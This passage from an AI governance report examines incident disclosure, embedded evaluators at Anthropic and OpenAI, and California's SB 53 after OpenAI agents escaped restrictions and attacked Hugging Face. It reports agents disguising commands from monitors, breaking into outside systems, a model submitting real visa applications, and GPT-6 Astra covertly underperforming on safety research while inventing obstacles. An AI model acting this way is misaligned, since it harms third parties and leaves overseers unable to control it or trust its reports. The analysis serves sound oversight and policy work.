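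OpenAI's announcement in July is weak evidence of its candour, because Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face might have exposed it, perhaps within days. Economic theory predicts that a company will disclose when its audience already knows that something happened and is likely to find out who did it.

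The weeks before the attack are a better test of voluntary disclosure, because nobody outside OpenAI could have exposed the company. OpenAI warned JFrog about its software but did not tell the public that agents had escaped their restrictions, apparently more because it failed to understand the warning signs than because it decided to hide them. Whatever the reason, Hugging Face received no warning.

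The August report is stronger evidence of candour, although OpenAI wrote it under pressure. On July 21, before the states sent their letter, the company had already promised further details, so the states' demands cannot explain the whole report, though they may have affected how much it contained. No one can say how much OpenAI would have disclosed if the agents had attacked only its own systems, as they did again between July 13 and 19.

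Whether disclosure succeeded also depends on what it was supposed to achieve. It gave security experts and other developers a detailed warning within weeks, which is a substantial benefit. But it did not prevent the attack, and the public still could not check OpenAI's account of what its staff knew beforehand. A publication deadline alone would have fixed neither problem. OpenAI would also have needed a reliable way to pass warnings to its leadership, and someone outside the company would have needed the authority to ask about them.

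Arriving late limited the outside investigators as much as their terms did. They arrived on July 29, 16 days after the agents' access to Hugging Face ended and about two months after an OpenAI team first noticed the message board. Evaluators with standing access might already have been on site when the team noticed the board, but someone would still have had to tell them about it.

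## Outside evaluators invited into Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and how the finished models behaved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar promise. No law required either company to do this. Such access is a more demanding form of voluntary disclosure than a system card or a pledge, because outsiders can see evidence before the company decides what to tell the public.

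### Why outsiders want to be inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself. Its argument is still sound, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model in that attack, so the model would never have had a pre-release test.

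Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, is difficult to govern through voluntary disclosure. A model that only employees use has no public users to complain, no outside security researchers looking for flaws, and no release date by which people expect a system card. The company may also keep retraining it, so there is no obvious moment to report on it.

Suppose a company's agents write some of the code for training its next model, and one of them introduces a flaw that weakens a safety test. Customers don't use that agent, so they can't complain about it. The next model passes the weakened test, and the company reports the pass in good faith in the model's system card. Whether anyone catches the flaw depends on who reviews the code and whether the company's monitors cover that agent. Apollo argues that many risks depend on such procedures as much as on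 the model, and outsiders can't learn much about procedures by testing a finished product.

### What each company agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced access for a team from METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and announced agreements covering Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

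| | METR at Anthropic | Four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | A separate topic for each evaluator |
| Access | Six people, with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Selected models, records and staff |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved |
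| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes, but Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Payment | None | None for Transluce, though OpenAI covers its computing costs |
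| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's promise | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. It may not demand a redaction from Apollo just because a finding is unfavourable.

The four evaluators at OpenAI have different jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to get around their developers' controls, and whether training encourages them to. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

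Goodfire's role is the hardest to call independent. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares it to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined.

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because no one was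 forcing OpenAI to do anything, but agrees that it does not keep Altman's promise.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If the logs are missing too, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm the remark. OpenAI can decline, in which case Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule stops an evaluator from publishing a mistaken remark as fact, but it also gives OpenAI more control over what Apollo can publish when OpenAI's records are worse.

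Transluce's publishing restriction also applies to the models that outsiders know least about. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public will not see the results. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside OpenAI's management will read them.

### Who can send the evaluators home

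Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators post inside large banks, but a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them. Gyges (2026) made this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* in September, before Anthropic had published its terms, and argued that METR had too few staff, was not meaningfully independent, and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke.

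Gyges questions METR's independence, quoting its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

Part of this criticism does not fit METR's record. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work and no donations from AI companies or their employees. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey. Anthropic still let METR carry out a much deeper assessment that August. This one case is some evidence against the fear that a harsh review will end the invitations.

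However, a good record does not give METR any right to stay. At OpenAI, the pilots end automatically unless the company agrees to more. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House accord, so dropping every evaluator would break a public promise, but either company could replace a demanding evaluator with a gentler one without breaking it.

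### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR started work inside Anthropic on August 12, two months before the company announced the arrangement. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI keeps speeding up the development of better AI, people will have less time to find problems in one model before the next arrives.

METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

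METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main measure was an index of model capabilities, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

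METR could also compare these figures with Anthropic's public statements. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

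METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public version said "less than two", and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. A rule against false statements would probably not have prevented this, because 1.97 is less than two. The public version left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company felt, and only someone who had read both versions could notice these omissions.

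METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models posed low catastrophic risk in July. But METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones, so it did not concede that its August report had been wrong.

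### The evidence METR could not publish

METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers".

This is a plausible safety reason, since publishing a faster way to do AI research could speed up every developer. But a company protecting its trade secrets would want the same redactions. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to publish and how much was only valuable to competitors.

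METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing and can't assume Anthropic had nothing to disclose. But METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR is more independent, but readers still can't check its conclusions.

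METR's later reports may contain more evidence. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but the arrangement it announced in October limits redactions to narrow categories. One of those categories is model architecture, so the practical difference will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets that category.

Outside evaluators can sometimes publish without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The difference may be that the speed of a company's research is probably more closely tied to its trade secrets than its agents' misbehaviour is. If so, outside evaluators will be least able to show their evidence on research speed, the subject on which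 Anthropic's public account was most misleading.

### Problems a company does not notice

Access and candour are of limited use when nobody has noticed the problem. On November 4, 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

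OpenAI compared matched coding tasks that it presented either as safety research or as work to make models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap. The lower completion rate on safety work was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI acknowledged that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

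A researcher who gave GPT-6 Astra only the safety tasks would have seen it fail 90 of 100 items. It also failed 84 of 100 when it had no such doubts, so the researcher could easily have concluded that the tasks were hard. Only the comparison exposed the problem. OpenAI's automated monitors should have caught the behaviour but mostly missed it.

The disclosure was candid and embarrassing, and other developers can now run the same comparison. But OpenAI could publish the finding only because its staff had become suspicious and investigated. A developer with the same problem whose staff had not investigated would have had nothing to report, even under a legal duty to disclose known risks.

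Outsiders can find some of what a company misses. In three weeks of testing with deep access, Rein and Kaufman found several weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its own agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026).

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on employees to tell them where to look. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. How freely employees speak depends partly on what they think will happen to them afterwards.

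On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

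The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and responded that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Companies need rules for sensitive information, and safety researchers can break them. But either way, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up. An engineer who is worried about a monitor may not know whether the details count as sensitive, and staying quiet is safer after three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute partly about contact with an evaluator.

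OpenAI's November agreements made the rules clearer. Employees on the approved list know they may speak to Apollo, which gives them some protection. But an employee whom OpenAI has not approved cannot raise a concern with Apollo in confidence, because Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies that January. But a company interprets its own policy, at least initially. If the public is to rely on employees to reveal what a company leaves out, those employees need protection that someone outside the company can enforce.

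### Reporting on models used inside the company

Embedded evaluators are expensive and few, so a company might also publish regular reports on its internal models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what such reports should contain. It covers models that do "privileged tasks", such as writing training code, generating training data or running safety tests, even if the public can also use those models. Its questions fall into four categories.

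| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Risks of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; test scores; their share of the company's internal computing | Rivals learn about research strategy and may speed up their own work; tests cost time and money |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work unsupervised; how much of their work experts review | Rivals learn how the company works; high autonomy attracts public or regulatory scrutiny |
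| Safety mitigations | Monitors and other safeguards; how the company has tried to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade the safeguards; weak results hurt the company's reputation |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how the company handles incidents and updates its rules | The company looks badly run, or avoids examining itself closely; rivals use its weaknesses to excuse their own |

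Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing a general summary and giving the sensitive details to a regulator or a trusted evaluator. On capabilities, for instance, a company could tell an auditor immediately which family a new model belongs to and tell the public after a short delay. On usage, it could say publicly that its agents write training code, but not which parts they write.

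They distinguish safety mitigations that shape a model's behaviour in training from those that catch it misbehaving. Publishing the general training method rarely helps an attacker, but publishing exactly what a monitor looks for might. The attacker could be the model itself if the description ends up in its training data.

In the governance category, as with test results, a company that must report what it finds has a reason not to look. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could keep their findings confidential to make companies less defensive. This would only partly solve the problem. Reviews may be more honest, but the public would learn less from them. If companies were also required to look, they would still be tempted to do so carelessly.

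Charnock and colleagues say a company that can't answer every question should start with four. It should explain which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and how much human experts review changes to the process for training its most advanced models. They suggest a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly.

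They concede that outsiders would have trouble verifying such reports, but argue that companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could be used against them later. Anthropic's August report suggests that this is too optimistic. The company gave a more favorable picture in the public version than in the private one without writing anything false, and readers could not have discovered the difference from the public record alone.

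A written answer to the last of the four priority questions can leave gaps. Suppose a company reports that experts review 95% of the 2,000 changes its agents make to the training process each month. That leaves 100 changes that nobody reviews, and the report may not reveal whether they are trivial. Reviewers may have spent an hour carefully checking each of the other 1,900, or only glanced at them. Charnock and colleagues therefore ask companies to describe their review methods as well, but reviewers may not follow those methods carefully. An evaluator with the access that METR has at Anthropic could pick 20 of the reviewed changes at random and ask the reviewers what they had checked.

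## California's SB 53 and the limits of a reporting duty

Pledges, audits and invited evaluators all depend on a company's consent. California made some disclosure mandatory with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the first American law of its kind, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in to them.

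### What the law requires

SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. Most of the law's duties fall only on "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. HubSpot, which builds agents on OpenAI's models, has no duties under SB 53 unless it trains a model above the computing threshold itself. The law therefore does not cover many of the companies with blank safety fields in the AI Agent Index.

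SB 53 mainly addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

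| Document | Contents | Timing | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How a large developer sets risk thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages internal use | Yearly review; 30 days to publish and justify a significant change | The public |
| Transparency report | A new model's intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | No later than the model's release | The public |
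| Internal-use summary | Any assessment by a large developer of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident report | The date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use | Within 15 days of discovery | The same office |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

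SB 53's transparency report requirement closes a loophole in the voluntary system. Google defended its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release "experimental". Under SB 53, that label makes no difference once outsiders can use the model. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but a company would struggle to claim that exemption for a model open to every user of its app. Models used only inside a company need no transparency report, so OpenAI did not have to publish one for the research model behind most of the July attack.

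A large developer that fails to publish or report, or breaks its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to recover. For a company just above the revenue line, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty for breaking a framework makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but the company still writes the promise, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less.

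SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban could matter in cases like Anthropic's August risk report, whose public version was accurate but arguably misleading about how much AI had sped up the company's research. A prosecutor would still have to connect research speed to catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

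The law's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

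An outside evaluator such as METR is not on that list of recipients, so an employee who took a concern directly to METR would probably have to rely on some other law for protection. SB 53 also does not protect evaluators from retaliation, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out.

### Trust, with less verification

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. Bommasani and colleagues responded with the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Scott Singer, who helped write the report, also led a guide to putting the approach into practice for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments have too little evidence to write detailed safety rules, that AI changes so quickly they might write the wrong ones,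 and that companies have most of the expertise. It therefore recommends that the state let companies design their own safety practices, require them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and give public bodies the means to check it.

SB 53 lost much of its outside checking before it became law. According to a mid-2025 analysis by a California Assembly committee, one draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and report how far they were involved with each new model, but it could apparently report no involvement and still comply. By September the committee was calling the bill "very light-touch".

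### The July incident and the four categories

A developer has to report only a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 defines through four categories.

| Category | What the law requires | The July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of model weights | Death or bodily injury as a result | No known injury |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A cyberattack without human oversight, but with limited financial harm |
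| Loss of control | Death or bodily injury as a result | The agents escaped, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception of the developer | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the definition within weeks of the attack and found that three of the four categories clearly did not apply, because each requires actual harm. On their reading, a developer would have to file a report if it lost control of a model and one person broke an arm, but not if an agent stole $900 million from customers without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer.

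The remaining question is deception. Arnold and Llerena could not tell in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that some agents had disguised their commands, which makes deception much easier to argue. But OpenAI maintains that no tampering it observed affected the logs available to its monitors. If that is true, the agents may not have subverted its monitoring in the sense the law requires.

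The exception for tests is a weaker defence because OpenAI had not designed its hacking test to make the models deceive it or attack a real company.

The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought an attack with no injuries and little financial loss fell far short of the mass harm the law describes. Someone could reply that about 700 agents jointly attacked a company without instructions, and that the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks as one route to catastrophe. Both positions are reasonable, but the developer chooses between them first, and it has an interest in choosing the one that requires no report. Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer often cannot know whether an incident shows greater risk until someone has investigated it, and reports are meant to make that investigation possible.

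SB 53 covers only incidents that involve a model above the computing threshold, and public data does not show whether OpenAI's research model was above it, according to LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, but only about 5% of the agents ran on it.

According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators at an August 10 hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", and the office later said the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Wijk and colleagues published the evidence of disguised commands 16 days after the hearing, so the state reached its view without the best evidence on the only category in serious doubt.

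A report would have added little in this case. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, so the report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's public announcement. It would have needed little more than a date and a short description. The reporting duty matters more for incidents with no outside victim to announce them, but the law's definition of a reportable incident excludes most of those too.

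### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI became the first major AI lab to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI describes these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

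OpenAI had a practical reason to want such a rule. Arnold and Llerena note that under voluntary reporting, companies that disclose information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI had just disclosed an embarrassing incident and drawn demands from 15 states. A legal duty would require its rivals to be equally open.

OpenAI's wording is still narrow. LawAI proposes a broader definition that would make certain events reportable as soon as they occur, even if no one is harmed. These include the theft of unreleased model weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, and an autonomous cyberattack. Developers would also report near misses and anything else they consider important to public safety. The table applies a plain reading of each text to three real events and one hypothetical.

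| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's wording | LawAI's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents use a message board and forbidden internet access (May) | No | Probably not | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July) | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
| An Anthropic model files test applications on a real government website (May and August) | No | Probably not | Probably, as a near miss |
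| A foreign government steals an unreleased model, injuring nobody | No | No | Yes |

Under OpenAI's proposal, companies would have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but probably not the warning signs that came weeks before it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that it applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. But according to Arnold and Llerena, California, New York and Illinois define "critical safety incident" identically, so a company that decides the July attack isn't reportable under California's law will presumably decide the same under New York's.

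The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own framework or failed to report a qualifying incident. But a company may lawfully keep an incident from the state if it falls outside the law's definition.

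OpenAI did notify European regulators about the Hugging Face attack. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains why that duty may not have covered the attack, even though OpenAI notified regulators.

Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The attack could plausibly count only as harm to property, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, as does a code of practice that OpenAI signed. Neither document is binding, although the Commission has said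 it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The Act also applies to models on the EU market, but OpenAI never intended to sell the model behind most of the attack. LawAI argues that the Act probably covers the incident because it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on July 9, and that a useful report would then have to cover the unreleased model too. OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the incident if all the models involved had been unreleased.

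OpenAI did not report another incident, in which its agents flooded the public software library RubyGems with hundreds of packages in May, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. On a generous reading, the European duty is broader than California's, but for now companies do much of the interpretation themselves.

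### Washington's requests and bills

No federal statute requires AI developers to publish a safety framework or report an AI incident, but the White House has told them to disclose incidents. In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had been asked to fill in a practice copy of a government form, could not load it, and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the real State Department website. Nobody processed the applications. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the White House's new AI task force then declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process. Federal agencies published voluntary incident-response practices the same month.

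*Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July with four cosponsors from both parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares Trahan's revised version with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

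The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, the strictest arrangement used for other products. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. SB 53 already allows California to let companies follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's, provided the federal standard is at least as strict.

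### Why a duty to disclose can fail

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure is among the most common and least successful forms of regulation in any industry. For a disclosure to work, lawmakers have to require the right information, companies have to present it properly, and readers have to notice, understand and act on it. People already skip most of the contracts, privacy notices and consent forms they receive, and each new disclosure leaves them less attention for the rest. Legislators like such laws anyway, because they cost the government little and few people object to them.

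This criticism is strongest for disclosures meant to help ordinary people make complicated choices. Few customers will read a frontier developer's safety framework before subscribing to a chatbot, but METR, journalists and rival companies do read such documents, and SB 53's incident reports go to a state office whose staff are paid to read them. The law could work even if no customer changed suppliers, provided these specialists had good information and could act on it.

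*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, the 2026 paper on training-data laws, describes three gaps in such laws, and SB 53 has signs of each. The specification gap is between a law's goals and the information it requires. The enforcement gap is between what the law requires and what companies do. The impact gap is between disclosure and any change in practice or public understanding.

The specification gap is the easiest to see. Legislators wrote that they wanted timely information about emerging risks, yet most of the reportable categories apply only after someone has been hurt. The internal-use summaries might have filled this gap, but they have to cover only the assessments a company chooses to make. LawAI points out that a company can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly. Requiring developers to publish every test creates a similar incentive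 to run fewer tests.

Enforcement is harder to judge from outside. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state is unlikely to learn of an unreported incident unless a victim, an employee or a journalist reveals it. If a company put the chance of that at one in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. The company might fear the scandal more than the fine, but it would fear the scandal even without the law.

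The 15-day deadline also starts only when a company discovers an incident, so a company that barely monitors its agents may never have anything to report. SB 53 gives the emergency office no special power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up after it receives a report. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, criticises the state laws for not specifying what evidence companies must keep.

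The public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions shared with legislators and the governor may have trade secrets redacted. The emergency office cannot pass a report to other developers whose agents might have the same fault, and SB 53 does not require the company that filed it to fix the problem.

The law's first year has therefore produced very little public evidence about incidents. The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has an online portal for reports, but the state has not yet published how many it has received. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the Cal OES page *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will be anonymous and aggregated. If it lists no incidents, readers will not know whether companies had none, failed to report them, or had only incidents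 that fell below the threshold. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also missed incidents at Anthropic and Meta, which gives the last explanation some support.

### Proposed repairs

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), written by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research group, makes seven recommendations for American states and the EU. The events of July illustrate the failure that each recommendation addresses.

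| Recommendation | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Include near misses | OpenAI had no duty to report the warning signs it saw in May and June |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The EU duty may not reach a model that was never for sale |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI chose its investigators and agreed the questions with them |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
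| Specify what data developers must keep | Outsiders worked from transcripts that OpenAI supplied, most with small gaps |
| Test safe harbors for early, honest reports | California cited OpenAI's own disclosures in its lawsuit |
| Require a plan to fix the problem, check that the company follows it, and share the lessons | A report can reach a regulator without changing anything |

Near misses come first because a company has no duty to preserve evidence or accept an investigator for an event that doesn't count as an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, already define an incident to include events that could have caused harm but did not, but they found no agreed definition as of July 2025.

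A broad definition could make serious incidents harder to spot. If OpenAI did lose control of its agents more than 80 times, as California alleges, a near-miss rule could produce that many reports from one company, many of them trivial. The emergency office would need people able to pick out the few that matter. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping most reports short, letting companies file the less urgent ones periodically, and setting fast deadlines only for the most severe.

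LawAI's proposals for California are more specific than GovAI's list. LawAI says the categories of reportable incidents should be events that anyone can observe, such as a model escaping its test environment, so that a developer doesn't first have to decide whether catastrophic risk has increased. Developers should have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they don't benefit from failing to look for them. The emergency office should be able to compel records and testimony, warn other developers in confidence, and add new categories without waiting for legislation. The last power would have been useful in August, when officials knew that the law did not cover an important event but could not change the definition.

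Singer and colleagues are more patient, calling SB 53 "a critical first step" and focusing on how California applies it: which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort incoming reports. Clear answers on coverage and detail would narrow the specification gap, and good sorting would help a small office act on the reports it receives. They also want the state to get enough information about serious incidents, increase the supply of qualified evaluators, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

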